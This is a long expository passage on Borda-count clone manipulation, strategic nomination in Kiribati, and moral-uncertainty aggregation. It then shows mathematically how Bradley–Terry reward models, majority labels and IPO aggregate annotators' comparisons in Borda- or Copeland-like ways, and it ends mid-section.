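The philosopher Michael Dummett supported the Borda count but thought that clones exposed a flaw in it. *The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (Dummett, 1998) discusses the well-known trick of helping an option y by adding an option z that every voter ranks immediately below y. The running example is a case of this, with C added below B.

We can calculate how many such additions a minority needs. Suppose a share p of voters prefers B to A, and its leaders add k options that everyone ranks directly below B. The average points are

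A: (1 − p)(k + 1), and B: (1 − p)k + p(k + 1).

B wins if p(k + 1) > 1 − p, where p is the minority's share and k is the number of extra options. A minority of any size can therefore make B win if enough options are added. A minority of 40% needs one extra option, and a minority of 10% needs nine.

The Dowdall points (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) are harder to exploit this way. A averages (1 − p) + p/(k + 2) and B averages p + (1 − p)/2. If p is 40%, the minority needs three extra options instead of one. If p is a third or less, no number of extra options is enough, because A's average never falls below 1 − p, and B's average is no higher than that.

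Opponents can respond by adding options or by ranking strategically. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes a contest between two parties, the Reds and the Blues, in which the Blues run two candidates against one Red. Red voters would like to rank the stronger Blue last, so the Blues choose at random which of the two to support. The Red candidate still wins by 220 points to 210 with 60% of the voters, but loses with 54%. The Reds can respond effectively only by running a second candidate, the Blues can then run a third, and so on. According to the post, a workable election would have to restrict who can stand, and that restriction would amount to a first round of voting.

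Dummett was not very worried about people using the trick deliberately, but he thought the underlying defect was real. Counting every step in a ranking as equal imposes what he called a "penalty for dissimilarity". In the running example, A is at a disadvantage because the menu has no similar option that A can beat on every ballot. Dummett proposed using the ballots to estimate how dissimilar voters consider the options, instead of treating the steps as equal. He worked out two sets of corrected scores, which often but not always cancel the effect of the added option. He also questioned whether cancelling it completely would be desirable, and case II shows why one might hesitate to do so.

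### Kiribati and Nauru

The Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru have used scores of this kind in national politics. In Kiribati, members of parliament used a Borda count to choose the candidates for president. Each member ranked four people, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals went on to a popular vote. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) describes the 1991 contest, when the government and a group of independents agreed to swap preferences. The table includes six of the eight contenders, and its last column shows the totals from the same ballots under the Dowdall points that Nauru uses.

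| Contender | First places | Borda points | With Nauru's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki (government) | 16 | 78 | 19.3 |
| Roniti Teiwaki (allied independents) | 12 | 69 | 16.6 |
| Boanareke Boanareke (government) | 0 | 68 | 11.3 |
| Beniamina Tinga (allied independents) | 0 | 63 | 10.8 |
| Teburoro Tito (opposition leader) | 10 | 53 | 12.2 |
| Tewareka Tentoa (other independents) | 3 | 22 | 5.5 |

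The two allied groups gave their second and third places to Boanareke and Tinga, whom nobody ranked first. This kept Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians, off the ballot. Boanareke and Tinga went home to their islands without campaigning and together won less than 10% of the popular vote, and Teannaki became president.

This was strategic ranking rather than cloning, but it relied on having minor candidates on the ballot to take the points for second and third place. If the same ballots had been counted with Nauru's points, Tito would have been nominated instead of Tinga, though the allies might then have ranked people differently.

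Reilly found no evidence of harmful strategic voting in Nauru, where voters must rank every candidate, but also very little evidence that it was absent. He thinks such manipulation is unlikely in mass elections because voters would need a lot of information and would have to coordinate. This reasoning applies less to adding clone candidates, which requires coordination only among the people who nominate them.

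### Saari's defence

The mathematician Donald Saari defends the Borda count by comparing it with other scoring rules. Reilly quotes his claim that the Borda count is the unique method "to minimize the number and kinds of ...". The claim rests on theorems from around 1990 about every menu that one can form from a set of options. For a fixed set of ballots, a scoring rule gives an order for each menu. Under most scoring rules, including plurality, we could choose an order for each menu at random, and some set of ballots would produce exactly those orders.

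Borda rules out some of these lists. Suppose that six voters rank three options r, p, q, five rank them q, p, r, and four rank them p, q, r. Option p beats q by 10 to 5 and r by 9 to 6, so it is the Condorcet winner, but it comes last under plurality, with four first places. A Condorcet winner cannot come last under Borda, because its win rate is above one half against every opponent, and the Borda scores of all the options, expressed as win rates, always average one half. In this example p comes first, with 19 points against 14 for q and 12 for r.

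Saari proved that every list of orders that can occur under Borda can also occur under any other scoring rule, but not the other way round. This is a good argument for Borda if we must use a scoring rule and want its results to agree across menus as far as possible.

The theorem is less helpful to someone worried about clones. It shows which inconsistencies are possible, not how often they occur, and a party that controls nominations can make a rare inconsistency happen often. Borda's remaining inconsistencies include Fishburn's reversal and a case where a 10% minority wins with nine extra candidates. The comparison also covers only scoring rules, which excludes methods such as ranked pairs.

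### Can a third option be evidence?

Another reply is that C should affect the result. By Maskin's reasoning, we can expect the minority to care more than the majority about the choice between A and B, because only the minority ranks C between them.

Maskin also defines a spoiler in a way that excludes C. He treats a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, and he defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes which of two others wins when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. C changes the winner, but no annotator ranks it first.

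Salles gives a more extreme example in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. Just over half the voters rank ten candidates in order from x1 (first) to x10 (last). The other voters have the same order except that x1 comes last. A bare majority prefers x1 to x2, but Salles finds it rather obvious that x2 is the best candidate. Under Borda, x2 averages about 8.5 points per voter and x1 about 4.5.

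This intuition, which many people would share, depends on how different the candidates from x2 to x10 are. Every voter ranks these nine together, so they are clones. If they are nine very different people, x1's last place on so many ballots suggests strong opposition to x1. But if x2's party nominated eight slightly worse versions of x2, the same ballots suggest only that nearly half the voters prefer that party's platform to x1's.

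The rankings are identical in both situations, so we have to know how the options were chosen. Maskin's inference assumes exchangeability, which is reasonable if the observer knows nothing about the options. The assumption fails if someone added C because it resembles B, since C would then be next to B on any ballot, whatever the gap between B and A. A set of AI responses can also contain near-duplicates, even if nobody added them deliberately.

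### Which options should count?

If scores depend on the menu, we need to decide which menu to use. Amartya Sen distinguished two versions of the Borda count in the 1970s. The broad version ranks all conceivable options once and picks the available option with the highest score. The narrow version ranks only the available options. If only A and B are available but C is conceivable, the broad version can pick B while the narrow version picks A.

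An advantage of the broad version is that it puts every option in a single order, and removing options from the menu cannot reverse the order of the others. The narrow version lacks this property, and Kenneth Arrow gave an example in 1951. Two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x wins with 10 points and z comes second with 8. If y dies and we count again with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7.

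Arrow used this example to motivate his independence condition, but Paramesh Ray pointed out in 1973 that it illustrates a different problem. Arrow's formal condition compares different sets of preferences, while in the example only the menu changes. The narrow version meets Arrow's condition when we apply it to choices from a menu, because this version uses only people's rankings of the available options. The broad version violates the condition because its choice between A and B depends on where people rank C, even if C is never available.

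The broad version also requires far more information, since people would have to rank every conceivable option. Someone would have to decide what belongs on that list and when two variants count as different options. In the running example, this decision determines the winner, because B wins only if C and its copies make up more than a fifth of the list. The broad version protects the result from later changes to the menu but makes it depend more on the initial list.

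### Borda scores for moral theories

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed using the Borda count to find a compromise between moral theories when someone is unsure which one is true. If each theory stated how much better one act is than another, and the theories shared a unit, the person could average the theories' values, weighting each theory by their credence in it (the probability they give it). In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that some theories provide no such numbers. Their example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second.

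For such cases, they recommend the Borda count. An act's score under a theory is the number of available acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. For each act, the person multiplies its score under each theory by their credence in that theory, then adds up the results. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that ranks three acts A, B, C and 40% credence in a theory that ranks them B, C, A. Under the first theory, the scores of A, B and C are 2, 0 and −2. Under the second, they are −2, 2 and 0. The weighted totals are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C, so the person should do B.

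*Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges two objections concerning the menu of options. One is that the rule violates contraction consistency, which requires the best option on a menu to remain the best when other options are removed. Under the rule, if C becomes impossible, the person should switch from B to A, even though the theories and the two remaining acts haven't changed. Counting over all conceivable acts would avoid this but would require listing them.

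The other objection is that there is no natural way to count acts. A person can give to charity by card or by bank transfer, today or tomorrow. If we divide A into four acts in the same way, A wins. MacAskill solves this by giving each act a weight, or measure, so that when we divide an act into finer ones, they share its weight. An act's score under a theory is then the total weight of the acts ranked below it minus the total weight of the acts ranked above it.

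We can work this out for the example. Let a, b and c be the weights of the three acts, which add up to 1. The combined scores are

A: 0.6(b + c) − 0.4(b + c) = 0.2(b + c), and

B: 0.6(c − a) + 0.4(a + c) = c − 0.2a.

B scores higher if C's weight, c, is more than 0.2. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to C's weight, so describing an act more finely makes no difference. It is difficult to decide what the weights should be.

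Tarsney (2019) doubts that any natural measure would work. He argues that it would make the recommendation implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the person's circumstances. Suppose C is walking away, and its weight reflects how many ways there are to do it. C's weight might be below a fifth in a small room with one door, so that the person should do A, but above a fifth in an open field, so that the person should do B. A fixed measure over all conceivable acts would not change with the surroundings, but we would have no obvious reason to choose one such measure over another.

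One alternative, adapted from Nehring's proposal, is to weight each opponent by its share of first places. The weights would then be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the credences that each act is best. They don't depend on the number of acts, and copies of an act would share its weight. A would win, but C's position would no longer matter, so the rule would discard the evidence about strength that Maskin wants to keep.

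Tarsney also objects that the rule seems to turn ordinal theories into cardinal ones. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 put equal steps between three acts, but the rule was meant for theories with no facts about the size of those steps. A defender could answer that the scores only count pairwise wins, but an ordinal theory gives no reason to weight every win equally.

Tarsney instead recommends the McKelvey uncovered set, which uses only pairwise majorities of credence. Roughly, it excludes an option if another option beats it and also does at least as well against every other opponent. In the example, A beats both B and C with 60% of the credence, so only A remains. Adding copies of B or C doesn't change this, because A beats the copies too. However, the method would also choose A if A were a catastrophe according to the second theory and the choice were trivial according to the first. No method that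 takes only rankings as input can account for this difference in stakes.

Borda's rule can also give bad results over a series of choices. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following the theory with the most credence can lead to a series of choices that every theory considers worse than the opposite choices, and he extends this objection to the Borda rule and other methods that avoid comparing values between theories. Suppose that someone will soon receive evidence that raises their credence in one of two theories from 50% to 60%, and will then choose between two acts. Following the more probable theory always gains 1 unit on that theory's scale and loses 10 on the other's. With only two acts, the Borda rule follows the more probable theory. If a theory is true, it will be the more probable one 60% of the time, so the expected result according to each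 theory is 0.6 · 1 − 0.4 · 10 = −3.4. Doing the opposite every time would give +3.4 according to both. The objection applies only to theories that have their own numerical scales, not to purely ordinal ones.

### When the menu changes people's preferences

So far only the scores have changed, but the set of options can also affect how people rank them. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes people more likely to choose the better of the two. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one puts it in the middle of the range.

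In a well-known study published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered 106 people a choice between 6 dollars and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share who took the Cross pen rose to 46%. If everyone had a fixed ranking, adding an option could lower the Cross pen's share or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. This one comparison is weak evidence, however, because a difference of 10 percentage points between groups of this size is only about 1.5 standard errors.

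In the other example, people split evenly between a camera for 170 dollars and a better one for 240 dollars. When a third camera for 470 dollars was added, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Fixed rankings could explain much of the middle camera's lead over the cheapest if the people who chose the most expensive camera would otherwise have bought the cheapest. Simonson and Tversky considered this implausible, since someone who wants the best camera will usually prefer the second-best to the worst.

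Later attempts to reproduce the attraction effect had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it appeared mainly when numbers described every feature of a product. It usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of 91 attempts reliably produced the effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first demonstrated the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only when people notice that one option is worse than another and have no strong preference beforehand. A 2021 experiment with real films by Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no effect. Evidence for the compromise effect is stronger. A 2016 meta-analysis found it on average across many studies, though its size varied with the design.

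In the running example, adding C helps B under the Borda count, and the attraction effect would help B too. Everyone ranks B above C, so seeing C might persuade some people to prefer B to A. To separate the two effects, we could ask one group to compare only A and B, and another to rank all three. If adding C affects only the scores, about 60% of each group will prefer A to B. If C also changes people's preferences, a smaller share of the group that ranks all three will prefer A to B, and no way of assigning points to ranks can recover what those people would have preferred without C.

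## How a reward model aggregates comparisons

A reward model gives each response a single score, so training it on comparisons from people who disagree combines their preferences into one set of scores. The usual training method does this much as the Borda count would. If every response can receive any score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the rewards rank responses by average win rate. In the running example, B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

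### From the loss to the Borda order

Write P(x, y) for the share of annotators who prefer response x to response y, r(x) for the reward of x, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). Each pair of responses adds

−P(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y, x) · log σ(r(y) − r(x))

to the loss, and training looks for the rewards that make the total as small as possible.

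Suppose we raise r(x) a little. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the first term changes at the rate −P(x, y) · (1 − σ(r(x) − r(y))) and the second at the rate P(y, x) · σ(r(x) − r(y)). Since P(x, y) and P(y, x) add up to 1, the sum of the two rates simplifies to

σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y),

which is the predicted win rate of x against y minus the observed one. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero over all of x's opponents. The model therefore gets the average win rate of every response right, but it can be wrong about individual pairs. In the running example the best fit is B 0.31, A 0 and C −1.24. (Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set A to 0.)

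| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction for A is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C, so A's errors cancel. The errors for B and C cancel in the same way. As with Thurstone's scale values, no set of rewards could fit all three pairs.

We still need to show that a higher win rate means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z on the menu. Then f(r(x)) is the predicted win rate of a response x, counting a comparison between x and itself as half a win. We include that comparison so that f is the same function for every response. By the condition above, f(r(x)) also equals the observed win rate of x, counted the same way. Since f is strictly increasing, the response with the higher win rate must have the higher reward.

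The proof depends on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, the derivative weights each error by an amount that depends on the gap between the two rewards, so the errors no longer add up to a difference in win rates. The proof also requires a curve that rises everywhere. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) considers curves with flat stretches, where two responses can have different scores but the same predicted win rates, and recommends ranking by Borda count instead of by score.

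If everyone prefers x to y and there are no other responses, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so there is no best fit. A common solution is to add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The predicted win rates then no longer match the observed ones exactly, but the rewards still follow the Borda order, because the extra term λ · r(x) in the derivative also increases with r(x).

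Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the response with the higher reward also wins a majority against the other, so there is no conflict to settle. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in nearly its present form, which does not need the assumption. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for the training of AI models, including the version with a penalty.

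### The gaps between rewards

The theorem does not determine the size of the gaps between rewards. The Borda count gives equal points for each step in a ranking, but the gaps between rewards depend on the logistic curve, so the same change in vote share widens the gap more when the split is already lopsided. With only two responses, a 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41, a 90–10 split 2.20, and a 99–1 split 4.60. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore adds more to the gap than moving from 60% to 90%.

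The gaps also depend on the comparison distribution, from which the developer draws the responses shown to annotators. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a pool containing A, B and C, with equal shares of A and B. The table shows the fit for different shares of C. The annotators' rankings stay the same throughout, and a comparison between two copies of the same response counts as half a win for each.

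| Share of C in the pool | Win rates of A, B, C | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.26 | 0, 0, −1.39 |
| 1/3 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.30 | 0, 0.31, −1.24 |
| 3/5 | 0.58, 0.78, 0.38 | 0, 1.10, −0.93 |

In the last row, B's win rate is 0.2 above A's and A's is 0.2 above C's, but the reward gaps are 1.10 and 0.93. B's lead over A is also more than three times as large as in the middle row, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

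If the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently, even the order can differ from Borda's. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the theorem for equal numbers of comparisons per pair and warns that it may fail otherwise. In the running example, A gets the highest reward if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. B's win rate averaged over opponents is still higher, at 0.7 to A's 0.6.

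These gaps matter because the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the base policy times exp(r/β). Suppose the base policy returns A, B and C equally often and β is 1. The rewards in the middle and last rows put the responses in the same order, but they lead to different policies. With the rewards in the middle row, the trained policy returns B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With those in the last row, it returns B 68% of the time and A 23%.

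A smaller β makes small gaps matter more. At β = 0.1, the middle row's lead of 0.31 makes the trained policy return B 95% of the time and A almost all of the rest. When A and B were the only responses, the policy trained with the same β returned A 98% of the time. Adding C to the comparisons thus nearly reverses the policy's behaviour, which is good for the annotators in case II and bad for those in case I.

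The most common response after training also depends on the base policy. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21, so if the base policy returned A 50 times as often as B, the trained policy would still return A more than twice as often. We can infer from the Borda order which responses training makes relatively more likely, but not which response will be the most common.

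### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects comparisons but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion the annotator was told to apply. They ask when a model fitted without this information still ranks responses by their average utility.

One sufficient condition is that hidden context acts like the same kind of noise on every response. Write the utility of a response as its average plus a random deviation. If the deviations of different responses are independent and have the same distribution, then the response with the higher average has the better chance against every opponent, so it has the higher Borda score. (The proof also needs small differences between deviations to be possible, as they are with normal or uniform noise.)

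This is a better description of one person who wavers than of groups who want different things. In case I, the minority values both B and C nine points higher than the majority does, while the groups differ by only two points on A. The deviations are neither independent nor alike, and the reward model ranks the wrong response first.

Their main example of a failure is a company that trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions by asking users which responses they find more helpful. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but leaves poorer students without information they may need to afford college.

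Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when a response mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2. But the comparisons split 80–20 against mentioning it, so the reward model scores that response 1.39 below the other. At β = 0.5, the odds of mentioning the grant fall to a sixteenth of what they were.

In this example, the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. But the reward model can fail even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. This happens in case I, where B still gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same point with three options whose average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first beats each of the others with 60% of annotators, but the second beats the third with 90%, which is enough to give the second the highest reward.

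They also prove that no other way of processing the comparisons could solve the problem in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical comparisons, as in cases I and II.

A response's Borda score is the average, over annotators, of its percentile among all responses according to each annotator's utilities. If an annotator's utilities follow a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, one two standard deviations above is at the 98th, and one three above is at the 99.9th. Going from one to two adds 14 percentage points, but going from two to three adds only 2. The reward model therefore gives very strong preferences less weight than an average of utilities would. If everyone's utilities were spread evenly over the same range, percentiles would be proportional to utility, and ranking responses by Borda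 score would give the same order as ranking them by average utility. Laplace assumed this uniform distribution when he derived equal steps.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Each option is labelled with a number a between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is always worth a. For an option at 0.8 or above, a hidden coin toss decides whether it is worth 2a or nothing. The option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda score is 0.5, lower than the 0.6 of the option that is always worth 0.5. The standard method learned utilities that closely followed the Borda scores.

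Giving less weight to extreme preferences is not obviously a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the response Borda favours as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also mention the usual criticism that Borda gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones.

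Real reward models show some evidence of such compromises. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labels say which response is more helpful and others say which is less harmful. They had an AI model relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the type of prompt would not reveal which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

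| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. A developer who knew which criterion each label reflected could train two models and decide how to combine them. This experiment doesn't show that the compromise follows Borda in particular, since many other ways of averaging the two criteria would also give intermediate results.

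### An incentive to misreport

Because the fitted rewards follow the Borda order, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. In the running example, the majority can put A first by marking C as better than B whenever they see that pair. If just over a third of the majority do so, B's average win rate falls below A's. If all of them do, the trained policy at β = 0.1 returns A 93% of the time instead of 5%.

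The minority prefers C to A, so it could also misreport, by saying that C is better than B. C would then get B's former comparison results and B's former reward of 0.31. The trained policy would return C 95% of the time, although everyone prefers B to C.

Misreporting does not always make the result worse. If only the majority misreports, the annotators get the better response in case I and the worse one in case II. Misreporting also requires some knowledge of what other annotators think, and one person who labels a few pairs out of many thousands has almost no influence. The incentive to misreport is more concerning when an organised group supplies a large share of the feedback.

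### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Developers who collect several labels for each pair often keep only the majority's answer and treat the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI systems have used majority labels. Every observed win rate then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of opponents it beats by a majority. Ranking responses by this number is a different voting rule, called Copeland's rule. In the running example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest reward.

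Copeland's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, which the Borda count does not. But it ignores the size of each majority, so the 60% who prefer A to B and the 100% who prefer B to C produce the same label. The data then contain no disagreement, and without a penalty the gaps between rewards would grow without limit. With the penalty on squared rewards, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, and its size depends only on λ. It is about 1.8 if λ is 0.1 and about 3.4 if λ is 0.01. When β is 0.1, even the smaller gap multiplies the odds of A against B by more than 40 million, so a 60–40 disagreement leads to a policy that almost never returns B.

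Developers can implement both Borda's and Copeland's rules because both need only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from these shares, so training a model on plurality or Dowdall scores would require collecting rankings of more than two responses.

### When rewards depend on limited features

So far, each response has had its own reward. Real reward models must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate the reward from features of the text. Responses with similar features therefore get similar rewards, and adjusting one response's reward during fitting also affects others.

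In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Fitting one is like training only the last layer of a language model. They proved that the fitted reward can rank a response below another that every annotator likes less, which violates unanimity. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. The Borda count never violates unanimity, and neither does a reward model that can give each response any score.

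We can interpret the features in their counterexample as length and clarity, measured relative to a typical response. Suppose 60% of annotators value the sum of length and clarity, while the other 40% care only about brevity. The annotators compare responses D, E and F, and the reward model must then score G as well.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
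| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.03 |

The majority ranks the first three responses D, E, F, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 60–40, so the best fit spaces the rewards equally, 0.27 apart. D and E differ only in length, so length has a weight of 0.27 per unit. E is one unit longer and one unit clearer than F, but their rewards also differ by 0.27, so clarity has a weight of 0. G is slightly shorter and clearer than F, so both groups prefer it to F, but the model gives it a lower reward.

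Annotators have not compared G with anything here, but including G in the data might not help. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three responses and let annotators compare all six. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the weights barely change, and the copy of F can differ from F in the same direction as G does.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure by comparing it to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a high loss because some of the labels contradict it. This limits how large the weights can be. The fit uses the weights where they reduce the loss most, on comparisons that are common or between responses with very different features. G and F have such similar features that misordering them barely increases the loss, even if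 all annotators agree on the correct order.

A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and weights kept within certain limits. Their examples need only three annotators. They conjecture that unanimity can also fail for deeper networks and transformers that work from fixed features. They construct each example after fixing the size of the model, so the proofs do not establish how often a large reward model would make such errors on ordinary data. The results also do not cover models whose features are trained along with the final layer, as developers often do.

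Unanimity matters even though large groups of annotators rarely all agree, because the "voters" can also be principles, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. With only a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, one response will often be better than another by all of them. It would be strange if a model trained on these principles gave a higher reward to the less helpful and more harmful response.

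They also found conditions under which the usual loss respects unanimity. Each comparison corresponds to a direction in feature space, given by the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference has the same length, and each voter's utility, like the reward, is linear in the features. If the size of the reward's weights is fixed, each voter's share of the loss depends only on the angle between the reward's direction and the voter's, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If the reward violated a unanimous preference, we could bring it closer to every voter by turning it towards the direction that everyone prefers. That would lower the total loss, so the original reward was not the best fit.

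The condition on length is necessary because unanimity can fail when some differences are longer than others, even if their directions are evenly spread. Developers can rescale the differences when they calculate the loss, but they may need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover all directions.

Even with such ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking that a linear reward could reproduce. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. With two groups of voters, following every majority would mean adopting the larger group's direction entirely, then switching to the other group's as soon as its share passed 50%. In many applications, a reward between the two directions may be preferable.

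Other methods enforce agreement with majorities directly. Ge and colleagues propose a version of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top. It considers responses in order of Copeland score and accepts one only if some linear reward could rank it there without violating unanimity. The resulting ranking respects all unanimous preferences and follows the majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. The guarantee assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

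In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this assumption. They add a separate correction to the linear reward of each response and calculate the smallest total correction that makes the rewards satisfy both requirements. A new response has no correction, so a developer can score it only with the linear part. They therefore choose the weights to reduce the number of unanimous and majority preferences that the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part violated 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

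## Training rewards set by rank, win rate or graded labels

The gaps between Bradley–Terry rewards come from the logistic curve, which turns vote shares into log-odds. Some newer training methods skip this step and use a response's win rate, or its rank among other responses, as the reward. This bounds the rewards but also builds an assumption about their spacing into the training objective. In other methods, annotators rate how much better one response is than another, and developers then have to decide what number to assign to "slightly better".

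### Win rates instead of log-odds

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose an objective that covers both log-odds and win rates. Draw a response y from the policy π and an opponent y′ from the comparison distribution, and let P(y, y′) again be the share of annotators who prefer y to y′. Training maximises

average of Ψ(P(y, y′)) − β · KL(π, π₀),

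where the second term is the usual penalty for departing from the base policy π₀ and Ψ is any function that never decreases. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(g(y)/β),

where g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y, y′)) over opponents. So g(y) takes the place of the reward. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, g(y) equals r(y) minus a constant, which gives the standard method. Azar and colleagues instead set Ψ(P) = P, so that g(y) is the win rate of y. They call this identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

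One reason for the change is that log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons and have no upper limit. Suppose B and C are the only responses and every annotator prefers B. The log-odds are then infinite, and the best policy never returns C, however large β is. Such unanimity can be an accident of a small sample. If 80% of all annotators prefer B, a sample of three will all choose it about half the time. With win rates, B scores 0.75 against an even mix of the two responses and C scores 0.25, because each response is compared with itself half the time. The trained policy returns B 99% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so the penalty still has an effect.

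Azar and colleagues compared IPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model, using the policy's own log-probabilities in place of rewards. With three options and one comparison per pair, DPO learned to always return the option that had won both its comparisons, at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the base policy when β was large. These were toy problems without language models. The problem is smaller for developers who train a separate reward model, because they usually regularise it, which keeps the rewards finite.

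IPO needs no reward model either. For a comparison in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, let

d = log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)),

which is how far training has shifted the log-odds of the two responses. The loss is (d − 1/(2β))². If A and B are the only responses, 60% of comparisons pull A's lead towards 1/(2β) and 40% pull it towards −1/(2β), so it settles at 0.1/β. This is the difference between their win rates, 0.55 and 0.45, divided by β. Every comparison has the same target, whether the annotator cared a great deal or hardly at all.

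In the running example, B ranks first under both IPO and the Bradley–Terry model. With equal shares of A, B and C in the comparison distribution, their win rates are 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30. If the base policy returns each equally often, IPO at β = 0.1 returns B 65% of the time and A 33%, while a policy trained on Bradley–Terry rewards at the same β returns B 95% of the time. Most of this difference arises because the two methods measure preference on different scales. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as vote shares, so a β of 0.4 for log-odds is roughly equivalent to 0.1 for win rates. With Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 0.4, the policy returns B 67% of the time and A 31%. The choice between the two methods matters more when one response beats nearly every opponent, because its log-odds can keep growing while its win rate is capped at 1.

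IPO's best policy still depends on which responses are compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives that policy as an explicit function of people's preferences, the base policy and the comparison distribution.

### Can preference data justify win rates?

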